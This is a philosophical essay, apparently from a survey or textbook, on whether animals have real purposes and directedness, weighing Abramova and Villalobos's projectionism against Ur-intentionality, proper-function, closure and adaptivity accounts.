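Abramova and Villalobos compare the purposes people see in animals to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They don't think people are foolish to see such purposes. People still see the lines as unequal after measuring them. Psychologists explain the illusion by the structure of the eye, or by a lifetime spent among straight edges and corners, but they never explain anything by saying that one line *is* longer. Villalobos also compares goals to the Sun's apparent motion around the Earth, which astronomers don't use to explain why a day lasts 24 hours.

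They draw from such cases the general rule that once we know the mechanism that produces an appearance, we may no longer treat the appearance as a working part of the system or use it to explain what the system does. Villalobos gives the example of a desert traveller who sees a pond with plants around it. A pilot overhead tells him that the plants are there but the pond isn't. Physics can explain why he sees a pond, but he can't explain how the plants survive by saying that they drink from it.

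Applied to animals, the argument runs as follows:

1. Animals look as if they act for goals.
2. Their complex stability explains why they look that way.
3. If a mechanism explains an appearance, the appearance is not a property of the system.
4. So having goals is not a property of animals.

The third step is too strong. Physicists explained why a kettle feels hot by the motion of its molecules, but its temperature is still real and depends on how fast they move. Similarly, if the traveller comes to a second pond that does contain water, optics and physiology explain why he sees it, just as they explained the mirage, but he can drink from this one.

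Explaining why something appears to be there doesn't tell us whether it is there. In each of Abramova and Villalobos's cases, somebody also checked the thing itself. A ruler shows that the lines are equal, astronomers found that the Earth turns, and the pilot looked for the pond. The explanation of the mirage doesn't include a pond, but the explanation of what the traveller sees the second time starts with light from real water. The explanation of an animal's apparent purposes also starts with something real, the animal's stability. We still need to know whether people have always meant the right kind of stability when they talked about purposes, or something else that isn't there.

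### The Sun's motion or temperature?

Purpose would be only an appearance, like the Sun's motion across the sky, if ascribing it meant claiming something that the mechanism rules out. Some ascriptions do claim this. The onlooker who thought that *x* was searching with a result in mind was wrong about the system, and pushing *x* to 10 would have shown him so. Villalobos likewise denies that a stable system's behaviour expresses a "teleological drive", and he is right that Ashby's mechanisms contain no such extra force. But a purpose needn't be anything extra, as the setting on the boat's autopilot showed. Similarly, when physicists explained heat by molecular motion, they stopped thinking of it as a weightless fluid but kept the concept of temperature.

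Purpose might also be like the Sun's motion if it depended on where the observer stood. Stability does depend partly on the observer's choices. Ashby describes a square card balanced on one edge, which is stable if pushed along the edge and unstable if pushed across it. The observer has to specify a variable and its limits, but the system's behavior then determines whether it is stable. With animals, even the choice of variables and limits is not entirely up to the observer. Ashby suggests finding the essential variables by experiment, changing one thing at a time and observing the effects. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one does not affect his survival, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30, he will soon die. In the Homeostat, by contrast, the limit was 45 degrees because Ashby built it that way.

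Purpose would be like temperature if some property of a system explained most of our judgments about its purpose and could also correct them. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench on the same winter day, but a thermometer shows that they are equally cold. Disturbing a system could correct our judgments about purpose in a similar way. A clockwork cat might walk to a bowl as convincingly as a real one. If somebody moves the bowl, the clockwork cat will walk to the old place, while the real cat will probably find the new one.

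Ashby seems closer to this side. He writes that "purposeful" refers to "a real characteristic of behaviour", though the word is hard to define. He describes an automatic anti-aircraft gun that corrects its aim using radar echoes from its target and from its own bursting shells, and sees "no incompatibility" between its being automatic and its seeking a goal. He says that one may regard a stable system that gets round an obstacle as blindly obeying the laws of its nature or as showing a rudimentary skill, and that "both points of view are reasonable". Villalobos cites this remark with approval, but adds that the second point of view captures only an appearance. That doesn't follow from Ashby's refusal to use purposes in his explanations, since heat is real even though we can't explain it by saying that the molecules are hot.

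The cube and the stone that rolls to the bottom of the valley pose the same problem for the comparison to temperature. If stability is enough for a purpose, a cube has the purpose of lying flat, which hardly anyone believes. Those who think that purposes are real therefore have to draw a line further up the series, at feedback, second-order feedback or the organism's dependence on its own activity. Abramova and Villalobos can object that every step adds only more physics, so any line will be arbitrary.

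The two ends of a series can still differ when the steps between them are small. A single molecule has no temperature but a litre of air does, even though no particular molecule makes the difference. Physicists can explain why temperature requires many molecules, because only then is their average energy stable enough to predict anything. Anyone who says that a thermostat or a cat has purposes and a cube doesn't needs a similar explanation for the difference.

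## Whether organisms are directed at their surroundings

Abramova and Villalobos distinguish "teleological directedness", which is aiming at a future state, from "sensorimotor directedness", which is an animal's orientation towards the things around it. Even if a cat has no more of a goal than a cube does, it might still be directed at its bowl, since it watches the bowl, walks to it and turns when somebody moves it, while nobody thinks that a cube is directed at the table under it. Abramova and Villalobos think that observers project both kinds of directedness. Their main opponents are Hutto and Satne (2015), who hold in *The natural origins of content* that intentionality can be real without content.

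### A frog that represents nothing

A frog shoots out its tongue at flies, but also at a scrap of black paper moving through the air. Philosophers have long argued about whether the frog's brain is representing a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food. Teleosemantics is the theory that a mental representation gets its content from the function for which evolution selected it. The theory is hard to apply here because the small dark things that moved past ancestral frogs were mostly flies, and the flies were food, so selection for catching one was also selection for catching the others.

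Hutto and Satne keep the appeal to evolutionary history but drop representation. Frogs that snapped at flies ate and left offspring, so today's frogs snap at them too. In their view, this history makes the snapping directed at flies, although nothing in the frog represents that a fly is there. They call this directedness Ur-intentionality, from the German prefix for "original", and think that content comes only later, with language. The directedness belongs to the whole frog, not to a state of its brain. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, add that biological norms are not norms of truth, so a frog that catches paper has failed to do what kept its ancestors alive but hasn't believed anything false.

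Ur-intentionality also differs from belief because it doesn't depend on how the target is described. Someone can believe that there is a fly in the room without believing that there is a *Musca domestica*, even if the fly is one. But a frog directed at the fly is directed at the *Musca domestica*. The philosopher Mark Rowlands objects that this leaves the target undefined. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno, 2024) reports his argument that the frog's mechanism is related in the same way to flies, brief stages of flies and undetached fly parts, so we can't say what the frog is directed at without saying how the thing appears to it. Hutto and Myin allow that things can look or feel a certain way to an animal, but deny that this amounts to content. They could also say that the choice among these targets makes no difference to the frog, since a tongue that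 hits a fly hits its parts. But then "fly" is our word for whatever the frog catches, and someone who thinks that observers supply the target could cite this as support.

### Smoke, tree rings and birdsong

Hutto and Satne do say that the frog is sensitive to information, but only in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire, where two states occur together reliably enough that one carries information about the other. The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the term "natural sign" for a thing from which one can learn about another in this way. The number of rings in a tree trunk is a natural sign of the tree's age, but it isn't a statement of the age, so it doesn't become a false statement if the tree fails to grow a ring in a bad year.

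Covariance of this kind is symmetric. Suppose somebody takes 100 one-second glimpses of a frog. A fly is within reach in 10 of them, a certain cell in the frog's eye is active in 12, and both things happen in 9. When the cell is active, the chance of a fly rises from 10% to 75%. When there is a fly, the chance that the cell is active rises from 12% to 90%. Each event is 7.5 times as likely given the other as it is overall. In this case, inferring the cell's activity from the fly is more reliable than inferring the fly from the cell's activity, so if reliability were enough for directedness, the fly would be directed at the frog's eye.

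So covariance can't explain why the frog is directed at the fly and not the other way round. Hutto and Satne add the history of selection, which explains why the frog has a mechanism that responds to flies. They also add that the frog as a whole uses the mechanism to catch its food, whereas the tree does nothing with its rings.

The neuroscientist Eric Thomson thinks these additions are already enough for content. In a discussion with Hutto and Myin, he gives the example of a young songbird, which hears an adult's song and may then go months without singing. Its first attempts are like a baby's babbling, but it gradually matches the song it heard, which a deafened bird never does. Thomson concludes that the bird's brain stores a template of the song, which can be more or less accurate, and compares the bird's singing with that template. Myin replies that hearing the adult changes the structure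 of the bird's brain, that this structure corresponds to the song, and that calling it stored information adds nothing.

The bird is a harder case for Myin than the frog, because the bird seems to learn partly by comparison with an earlier standard. But a comparison can show a mismatch without showing that anything is false. A key that a locksmith is still filing may not fit its lock, but that doesn't make the key false. The bird example makes it plausible that animals have internal standards, which is less than Thomson wants to establish.

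### Wine, rust and candle flames

Abramova and Villalobos first attack the idea that responding to some things and not to others is a sign of intentionality. They go through a series of conditions that a defender might propose, and match each one with something that isn't alive:

- **Selective response.** Water mixes with wine but not with oil, and the noble gases react with hardly anything. Nobody concludes that water is directed at wine. A defender can answer that the water doesn't survive the encounter as water but becomes diluted wine, whereas a bacterium that takes in sugar is still a bacterium.
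- **Remaining the same thing.** An iron bowl reacts with moisture and oxygen and grows rusty, yet it is still a bowl. By Maturana's definition it even adapts, because its structure changes while its organisation stays the same. The defender can answer that the bowl just sits there, and that an organism's own activity keeps it from falling apart.
- **Internal activity.** When somebody heats a layer of liquid from below, the warm liquid rises, the cool liquid sinks, and past a certain temperature difference the flow settles into regular convection cells. The cells keep their pattern for as long as heat flows through them, unless the heating becomes too strong. But the heat comes from outside, so the defender can ask for a system that keeps itself going.
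- **Self-maintenance.** The heat of a candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and feeds the flame.

Some complexity theorists accept that flames and stars have a primitive sort of purpose. Abramova and Villalobos think Hutto and Satne must either agree and call flames Ur-intentional, or give a principled reason why Ur-intentionality starts with organisms.

Villalobos himself gives one reason to distinguish cells from flames. A cell makes the molecules it consists of, whereas a flame makes carbon dioxide, which drifts away and never becomes wax. This difference is real, but it concerns how a cell produces itself, and it isn't obvious why something that makes its own parts should be directed at anything else.

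A history of selection is a better candidate for what separates organisms from flames. No flame reacts with oxygen because earlier flames that did so left more descendants. Hutto and Satne made this history part of Ur-intentionality from the start, and Abramova and Villalobos describe it when they set out the theory, but none of the conditions in their series includes it. The series works better against enactivists such as Evan Thompson, who trace meaning to how an organism keeps itself alive. Whether a history of selection can give anything a purpose is a separate dispute about biological functions.

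One might also require that a system respond to signs, which can occur without the things they indicate. A flame responds directly to the oxygen it burns, so no false sign of oxygen can affect it. The frog responds to a pattern of light on its retina before it has touched the fly, and the pattern can occur without the fly, which is why the black paper fools it. The bacterium that swims towards a compound it can't digest also responds to a sign. So does a thermostat, since a match held under its sensor will turn the heating off in a cold room. This criterion gives a reason to exclude flames and rusty bowls, but it also includes some very simple machines.

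### Skill and learning

In *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015) object to Ur-intentionality because it includes simple machines. They agree that there is intentionality without content, but they read Hutto and Satne as claiming that Ur-intentionality consists of tendencies to respond to particular targets. They say such tendencies are easy to come by, because guided missiles and thermostats have them too.

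Kiverstein and Rietveld's alternative, skilled intentionality, is an individual's selective openness to affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer to a creature with the right abilities. A bicycle affords riding, and once a girl has learned to ride, she experiences its pedals and handlebars as things she can act on. Kiverstein and Rietveld distinguish the *landscape* of affordances, everything that a species' way of life makes possible in a place, from the *field*, the few affordances that matter to one individual at the moment. When a rabbit nibbling a carrot hears a rustle in the bushes, the carrot matters less to it and the nearby hole matters more. The rabbit was already somewhat ready to run while it ate. A mechanism with one trigger and one response lacks this readiness, and Kiverstein and Rietveld concede that a tick, which drops from its branch when it smells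 a mammal's skin, may be no more than a few such mechanisms.

This is a better description of rabbits, but it gives strict naturalists little reason to change their minds. Kiverstein and Rietveld say that some affordances stand out because an animal tends towards a relative equilibrium with its surroundings and is attracted to whatever would bring it closer to it. Abramova and Villalobos can reply that this is again the stability of many interacting variables. A robot vacuum cleaner that weighs a low battery against a dirty floor is also ready for more than one thing. The robot presumably lacks the felt tension that, according to Kiverstein and Rietveld, guides a skilled agent towards a better grip on its situation. If rabbits feel this tension, they really do differ from missiles, but the difference is then one of feeling, and it is hard to find out whether a frog feels anything of the kind.

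Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno have a different complaint about Hutto and Satne, namely that evolution may equip an animal to be directed at things without explaining how the individual comes to be so. They think that it learns to, by attending to ever more useful features of what reaches its senses. Beginners at catching a ball may rely on its shadow or its noise, while experts rely on a quantity called tau, the size of the ball's image divided by the rate at which the image grows. For a ball of width *w* at distance *D*, coming straight on at speed *v*, the image has an angular size of about *w*/*D* and grows at a rate of *wv*/*D*². So

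tau = (*w*/*D*) ÷ (*wv*/*D*²) = *D*/*v*

which is the time left until the ball arrives, if its speed stays the same. A ball 20 centimetres wide, 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second has an image of 0.02 radians that grows by 0.01 radians per second, and it will arrive in two seconds. The catcher doesn't have to know its width, distance or speed.

Studies of people balancing poles, punching falling balls and intercepting moving objects support this account of learning. It explains less well where directedness comes from, because it starts with a learner who already has a goal and looks for better ways to reach it. Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno explicitly decline to argue with Abramova and Villalobos, who deny that there is such a goal. An experiment from the 1940s suggests that the frog doesn't fit the account well either. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated one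 of a frog's eyes by 180 degrees and covered the other. When a fly appeared, the frog struck in exactly the opposite direction, and it never learned to do better. Villalobos says that frogs do adjust after less drastic operations, but a frog's aim seems to depend more on its wiring than on practice.

### The view from a synapse

The other attack, which Villalobos takes from Maturana, also uses Sperry's experiment. The feedback loop from an animal's senses to its muscles and back through its surroundings has no first or last step. Villalobos concludes that the sensorimotor system has no inputs or outputs of its own. The system closes through the world rather than being sealed off from it, so the air and the pond are one more link between muscles and eyes.

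In his view, even the words "sensor" and "effector" are conventional. A light-sensitive cell in the eye turns light into electrical signals, and a muscle fibre turns electrical signals into movement. Since both convert one form of energy into another, we could just as well say that the muscle senses the nervous system and the eye acts on it. We don't because we stand outside the animal, in the gap between its muscles and its eyes, and take that gap for "the world". There are also gaps inside the animal, such as the synapse between two nerve cells, where one cell releases a chemical that crosses to the next and affects it. Abramova and Villalobos imagine an observer in that gap, who would treat it as the world and describe the rest of the circuit as directed at it. Villalobos compares such descriptions to calling a moving object "approaching" or "receding", which depends on where the observer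 stands.

Villalobos uses a thermostat to explain why there is a fly where the frog's tongue lands. The heater comes on when the room is at 18 degrees because somebody set the thermostat to respond at that temperature and put the heater in the same room. Similarly, the frog strikes when there is a fly because the fly's appearance triggers the strike, and it strikes in the right direction because evolution wired it that way. Changing the wiring, as Sperry did, changes the direction. According to Villalobos, the rotated frog makes no mistake, since its nervous system keeps the same kind of internal correlation as before. He also imagines taking the fly away while holding the frog's retina and nervous system in the state the fly produced. The nervous system can't tell the difference, just as the man below decks keeps his numbers in order without knowing about reefs.

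The thought experiment shows that the frog's nervous system has access to flies only through their effects on it. But Hutto and Satne ascribe directedness to the whole frog, whose tongue either hits a fly or misses. Villalobos explains the frog's aim by saying that evolution set the frog to respond to what are usually flies, which is most of what Hutto and Satne mean by Ur-intentionality. Their disagreement is more about whether to call this "directed" than about how frogs work.

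The claim about inputs is also too strong. If *s* is what reaches the frog's senses and *m* is what its muscles do, a closed loop has *m* = *f*(*s*) and *s* = *g*(*m*). But flies arrive whether or not the frog has moved, so the second equation should be *s* = *g*(*m*, *d*), where *d* is an input consisting of whatever happens around the frog that it didn't cause. Villalobos could answer that outside influences also enter at other links in the loop, as when a drug reaches a synapse. That is a fair reply, so the arrival of flies doesn't by itself give the gap outside the frog a special status.

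Villalobos says that a thermostat whose heater is in another house is an open system rather than a closed one. Its input is the temperature in one house, and its output is heat in the other. If the frog isn't directed at anything because it has no inputs or outputs, then, oddly, this thermostat has a better claim to directedness than either the frog or a correctly installed thermostat.

### Which side does the adjusting

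An organism and its surroundings can affect each other in a loop with no starting point and still play very different roles in it. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) define an agent as an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its exchange with its surroundings and helps to sustain itself by doing so. One of their requirements is that the relation be asymmetrical. In Ashby's example, a grown cat moves closer to the fire when it burns low, but the fire doesn't burn higher to keep the cat warm when the cat moves away. Both affect how much heat reaches the cat's skin, but only the cat changes its behavior in a way that keeps its temperature within limits.

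When a kitten learns about a fire, the connections that change are in the kitten and not in the fire, wherever an observer stands. Somebody inside one of the kitten's synapses could call the synapse "the world", but he would find the same thing if he traced the whole circuit. Abramova and Villalobos rely on this fact when they explain learning, since the second feedback loop they take from Ashby rearranges the animal's own circuits. Not everything is relative in the comparison with motion either. Whether a car is approaching depends on the observer, but when it brakes, its passengers lurch forward and people standing at the roadside don't.

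The closure argument holds for Ashby's Homeostat. We can call any one of its units the animal and the others its surroundings, and nothing in the machine favours one choice over another, because every unit can change its own settings. The observer therefore decides where to draw the line between system and world. The same is not true of a cat and a fire. Two cats circling each other are more like the Homeostat, but we would naturally say that each is directed at the other, not that neither is.

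Even if "regulates" is an observer's word, as Villalobos might say, his theory depends on the difference between a part that changes its settings and a part that doesn't. His stronger reply is that regulation doesn't determine what an organism is directed at. The cat adjusts to the fire, to the warmth on its skin and to the state of its own nerves, and the asymmetry doesn't settle which of these is the target. To pick out the fire, we have to add something, such as the history that Hutto and Satne appeal to or the fact that the cat follows the fire when somebody moves it.

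### If only one attack succeeds

The two arguments have different consequences. If the argument from wine and candle flames works but the one from the closed loop doesn't, then frogs really are directed at flies, but directedness is common and perhaps a matter of degree. Guided missiles would have it, and flames might. Hutto and Satne could still say that content developed out of directedness, much as life developed out of chemistry although most chemistry isn't alive. But they could no longer use it to say where minds begin, and we would learn little from finding it in an animal or a machine.

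If the closed loop rules out directedness but there is still a sound distinction between organisms and flames, that distinction must be based on something else. A biologist could still use ancestry and wiring to explain why the frog's tongue meets flies, and could explain why no flame has such an ancestry. But the biologist could no longer infer from this history that the frog is directed at flies. Content would then have to arise among creatures that fit their surroundings and one another without being directed at anything, as Abramova and Villalobos believe it did.

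## Accounts on which living things have purposes of their own

A heart pumps blood, and it also makes a thumping noise. Searle thinks pumping is its function only because we value survival. Other philosophers think its function depends on facts about the organism, whatever we value. Some look for these facts in the organism's ancestry, and others in the way its parts or habits sustain one another. If any of them is right, organisms have purposes of their own, unlike rivers and stars, and these purposes are ordinary natural facts that don't require a soul.

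### What hearts were kept for

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of its being there. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they clear water off the glass. Natural selection explains the presence of hearts in a similar way, without a designer. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived to have young, and the young inherited similar hearts.

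Our ancestors' hearts thumped as well as pumped, so we can't find the heart's function by listing what those hearts did. We have to ask which effect helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. An ancestor whose heart pumped silently would have done about as well as its neighbours, while one whose heart thumped but moved no blood would have died very young. So we have hearts because they pump blood. Thumping now saves lives too, since doctors listen to it for signs of disease, but people had hearts long before they had stethoscopes, so thumping is still not a function of the heart. It might become one if doctors went on listening for thousands of generations and people with more revealing heartbeats left more children.

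Wright's conditions let in too much. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine. Before he can mend it, the escaping gas knocks him out. The break is still there because it lets out gas, and gas escapes because the break is there, yet nobody thinks that the break is *for* letting out gas. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, avoids this result by requiring the right kind of descent. On her definition, which she calls very rough, a thing can get what she calls a proper function in two ways:

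- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it has inherited from them, and it exists because they did F.
- Something else produced it, and that producer has the function of getting F done and normally does so by making things of this sort. Millikan calls this a derived function.

The break in the hose isn't a copy of earlier breaks, and nothing made it in order to release gas. A can opener of a completely new design isn't a copy either, but it gets a derived function from its inventor's intention to open cans.

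The definition also handles Searle's example of people who value noise above survival. Their hearts would still have the function of pumping, since they would be copies of hearts that lasted because they pumped. But a function of this kind needn't be good for the organism. Inside a tumour, cells that evade the immune system leave more descendants than cells that don't, so evasion becomes a proper function of whatever feature makes it possible, even though it can kill the patient.

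### A heart without a history

Millikan herself raises the hardest case for her view. Suppose molecules drifting at random happen to come together as an exact double of you. Philosophers usually call such a double Swampman, after a similar story by Donald Davidson. His heart pumps just as yours does, but it resembles earlier hearts only by coincidence, so by Millikan's definition it has no function. When he scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either.

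She accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. Competent English speakers have mistaken pyrite for gold because it has the marks they use to identify gold. Similarly, she says, the double's heart has the marks of a purpose without having one. The marks are only signs of a purpose, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity but isn't what acidity consists in. In the real world, everything that complex and well equipped to survive has had the right history, so the marks never mislead us.

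That is a good defence against the complaint that most of us would *say* Swampman's heart had a function. But the comparison with gold is less convincing in another respect, because gold's atomic number explains how it behaves now, including why it doesn't rust as pyrite does, whereas no test could distinguish Swampman's heart from yours. If one of his valves began to leak, a surgeon would repair it and expect the usual benefits. Real animals can be in a similar position. When a useful mutation first appears, the new trait has no proper function until later generations inherit it because it helped.

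A projectionist will object, correctly, that history is not a present property. Ashby's point about memory applies here, because a past state no longer exists and so can't act on anything. Villalobos claims that purposes play no part in how organisms work, and a heart with a different past would pump in the same way. A heart's proper function explains why hearts exist, but not what a particular heart will do next. Still, it doesn't follow that an observer has projected the function. A stone is a fossil only if it formed from the remains or traces of a living thing, and a mineral growth of the same shape isn't one. Being a fossil therefore depends on history, but not on an observer, since fossils existed millions of years before anyone could describe them.

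### Parts that maintain one another

Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017) that an organism's present organisation gives it ends. Central to their account is the "constraint", which channels a process without being used up in it. An artery guides the blood and is almost unchanged by a minute of flow. Over a longer time its wall decays, and cells rebuild it with oxygen and nutrients from the blood. The heart keeps the blood moving and depends on the arteries that supply its muscle. A set of constraints has *closure* when each member depends on another for its upkeep and contributes to the upkeep of another. The parts then jointly maintain the conditions of their own existence. Mossio and Bich identify this self-maintenance with the organism's end, and a part's function with its contribution to that end.

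On this account, the heart is for pumping because the lungs, liver and veins depend on its pumping, and the heart depends on them. Thumping is not its function, because nothing in the body depends on the thumping. Barandiaran and Rama, who work in the same tradition, add in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that the other organs also need the heart to pump at a certain rate, which changes with the state of the rest of the body. Swampman's heart also has a function on this account, from his first moment, since his organs depend on one another as ours do.

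Searle was right that calling one heart better than another requires a standard. The account's main attraction is that it offers one that doesn't come from observers. If closure supplies the standard, a heart does well when it does what the organism, and therefore the heart itself, needs to keep existing.

Abramova and Villalobos wanted a principled reason for counting organisms but not candle flames, and closure provides one. The flame uses up the wax, so the wax isn't a constraint. The wick guides the melted wax, but the flame didn't make the wick and gradually destroys it. That leaves at most one constraint, the flame's own pattern of heat and rising air, and closure requires at least two that maintain each other. A riverbed fails for the same reason, although the water deepens the channel that guides it. The best reason for requiring two is that parts that maintain one another can do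 different jobs, so we can say what each is for.

Reproduction is a harder case for closure than the flame. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and its reproductive organs do nothing to keep it alive. Selection easily explains what those organs are for. Defenders of closure have proposed treating parent and offspring as one system extended over time, but the parent's parts don't depend on the offspring the way a heart depends on lungs.

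The projectionist's reply is that closure is one more mechanism. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, would at least deny that it is a mechanism of Ashby's sort. Ashby describes how fixed components change their states, they argue, whereas an organism also produces the components. They cite the embryologist Paul Weiss, who distinguished a cell's operation from its maintenance. Weiss also proposed that something is a system if the whole varies much less than its parts do:

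*V*(whole) ≪ *V*(A) + *V*(B) + …

Suppose the heat output of each of two heaters has a variance of 4. If they vary independently, the variance of the total is 4 + 4 = 8. If one tends to turn down when the other turns up, with a covariance of −3, that variance is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. In the second case, the heaters pass Weiss's test because they compensate for each other, as the parts of Ashby's machines do. But neither heater makes or repairs the other, so they are stable but lack closure.

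The difference is real, but Ashby's method still applies to organisms. If an organism keeps rebuilding the parts that determine how it responds, we can include those parts in the description of its present state, and each state will again lead to the next. Closure is therefore a mechanism, as its defenders would agree, and this refutes them only if a purpose has to be more than a mechanism. A better objection is that something can be necessary for a process without being there for its sake. A bonfire needs wood, but the wood isn't there for the sake of the fire. However, nothing the fire did explains why the wood is there, whereas a heart is there today partly because it pumped yesterday. The objection fails because closure meets Wright's two conditions within a single lifetime.

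### Keeping away from the edge

In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living beings as purposeless machines. Varela later changed his mind, and in *Life after Kant* (2002) he and Andreas Weber derived purpose from autopoiesis, an organism's production of itself. They argued that this process sets the organism apart from its surroundings, and that whether the organism continues to exist depends on what it does. Things around it therefore matter to it. Sugar, for example, is food only because there are cells that live on it. Kant had thought that we can't help judging organisms as if they had purposes, whereas Weber and Varela concluded that they do have them.

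Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 2005 that self-production is all or nothing. A cell that has 50 units of stored energy, uses one a minute and dies when they run out is producing itself as fully after 49 minutes as after one. Self-production distinguishes the living cell from a dead one, but it doesn't make minute 49 any worse for the cell than minute 1. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards or away from the limits within which it can survive, and when it is moving towards them, it acts to reverse direction. A second cell might start with the same 50 units but begin to swim whenever its store is below 20 and falling. This cell responds to its falling store from minute 31, which the first cell never does.

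The system we worked through with a pencil changed its setting only after *x* had crossed a limit. It could wait because *x* still existed beyond that limit. An organism that crosses a lethal limit cannot try another setting, so it has to respond beforehand. Ashby could get the same effect by placing his limits well inside the lethal ones, so adaptivity is closer to his ultrastability than it first appears. Di Paolo's main addition is that the system's own existence depends on the variable it regulates.

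The projectionist replies that "good for the organism" is the observer's comparison. The observer compares a cell that found sugar with the same cell had it found none, and calls the first better off, but the cell itself makes no such comparison. This reply succeeds against Weber and Varela, because nothing in how the first cell works corresponds to better or worse, and only someone who knows where the limit lies can say that minute 49 is dangerous.

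The objection is less successful against Di Paolo, because the second cell moves differently when its store is falling, so part of the comparison takes place in the cell. The real bacterium we began with is a harder case, since it regulates a sign of food rather than its distance from death. Still, biologists discovered the link between that sign and the cell's survival rather than supplying it themselves. The observer may still supply the judgment that staying alive is good for the cell, since a person who knew everything about the cell's chemistry could deny this without getting any of the chemistry wrong.

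### Goals that come from habits

Staying alive is too general a purpose to explain most of what animals do, so Barandiaran and Rama look for more specific goals in habits. The more often an animal performs an action, the stronger the connections in its nerves and muscles that produce it, and the more likely the animal is to repeat it. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a parasite, but many habits that come to depend on one another form a behavioural identity that the animal can maintain or lose. This is much like closure, with actions in place of organs. Such habits require nerves and muscles, so on this account cats have purposes but bacteria do not.

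Scientists have often defined a goal as an attractor, a state that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a ball in a valley tends towards the bottom. Barandiaran and Rama point out that by this definition nothing could ever fail, since wherever a system ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They suggest that a goal is a temporary attractor, which the animal's whole organisation sets up and later dissolves. They compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet that changes shape as the ball moves, where the agent is whatever keeps reshaping the sheet, rather than the ball.

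They set three requirements for acting towards a goal. First, the goal has to shape the behaviour from its start. A man who finds a 50-euro note in the street wasn't walking there to get it, though he does bend down to get it. Second, the agent has to be able to correct for disturbances and get round obstacles. Third, what the agent does next has to depend on whether it succeeded. After a success, it stops and goes on to something else. After a failure, it tries again, varies what it did, finds another means, or gives up and pursues another goal. Somebody at a party who wants ginger ale looks in the fridge and the pantry, then tries a shop and finally a café. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme isn't responding to the result.

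The first requirement doesn't help much with a definition, because it already mentions a goal. The other two explain what Sommerhoff's rat has that a stone rolling into a valley lacks, which the levels reply did not. If a ledge catches the stone halfway down, the stone does nothing to get past it, and once it reaches the bottom it does nothing further. Ashby's Homeostat comes closer, because it tries other settings after a failure and stops when one works. But its success isn't a step towards anything else, and its existence doesn't depend on a web of such activities.

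Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and a baby between 8 and 12 months old finds it there. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at B while the baby watches. If the baby then has to wait a few seconds, it often goes to A again. More trials at A make the mistake more likely. In one variation, the experimenters moved babies to the other side of the table before the B trial. The babies turned to the same side as before, which now took them to B, and found the toy.

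Piaget, who discovered the A-not-B error, attributed it to the baby's idea of the object. Barandiaran and Rama follow a later explanation, in which the baby's looking and reaching are not coordinated. The baby looks towards B, where it saw the toy go, but reaches for A out of habit from the earlier trials. They conclude that an error is a failure of coordination among an animal's own activities, so identifying one doesn't require comparing the animal with its ancestors.

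But a mismatch between looking and reaching doesn't tell us which went wrong. Barandiaran and Rama say that a bare habit has the goal of repeating itself, and by that standard the reach to A succeeded. It is a mistake only if getting the toy matters more than repeating the habit. The projectionist will say that we rank these goals ourselves, because we know what the game is about. The best evidence that the baby ranks them is that, after searching in the wrong place, babies look more at the people around them, and experimenters told Barandiaran and Rama that some then go straight from A to B. If this is common, the baby is correcting its own mistake by its own standard. However, the evidence is thin, because Barandiaran and Rama found hardly any published record of what babies do at this point.

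### Malfunction

Physics can describe blood leaking through a valve in a cat's heart just as it describes water seeping out of a pond, but a vet will say that the valve is faulty. Someone who holds that purposes are only projected has to explain what makes this true, if it is true. The explanation can't be that the leak surprises observers, because a vet who expects an old cat's valve to leak still calls it a fault. Nor can it be that leaks are unusual, because if a disease made most cats' valves leak, most cats would have faulty valves. And people can call a heart faulty without wanting the animal to live, as when a pest controller agrees that a rat's heart is failing.

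The projectionist's best answer is that we adopt survival as a standard when we describe organisms. Chess commentators similarly call a move a blunder whichever player they want to win. This explains why vets agree and how one of them can be wrong. But it makes purposes relative to a description rather than unreal, and anyone who thinks they are unreal must treat the vet's diagnosis as false or figurative. It also doesn't explain why survival and reproduction work so well as standards throughout biology, when an animal's weight, say, would not. On both the selection and closure accounts, they work because organisms have the parts they do as a result of what those parts contributed to survival or reproduction.

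Millikan also uses malfunction as her main argument against rival theories of function. The philosopher Robert Cummins defines a part's function as a capacity that helps explain what a larger system can do. By this definition, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although they aren't for anything. A diseased heart that can't pump lacks that capacity, so pumping isn't its function by Cummins's definition, even though it is still for pumping. Similarly, a mating display that attracts no mate is still for attracting one.

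Philosophers disagree about whether historical accounts of function handle malfunction any better. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction defended*, responds to Paul Sheldon Davies, who argues that historical accounts make malfunction impossible. Roughly, he argues that selection favoured hearts that could pump, so a heart that never could isn't of the kind selection favoured and has no function to fail at. Sullivan-Bissett thinks historical accounts need adjusting to meet this objection. The objection also matters for teleosemantics, which, as she explains, derives content from function and so needs a notion of function that allows for failure. Millikan's derived functions suggest one repair. If an illness in the womb disrupts a process that normally makes pumping hearts, the malformed heart still has the function of pumping, because the process that made it has the function of making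 hearts that pump. But if the fault lies in a mutated gene, Davies can question whether the process itself is still of the kind selection favoured.

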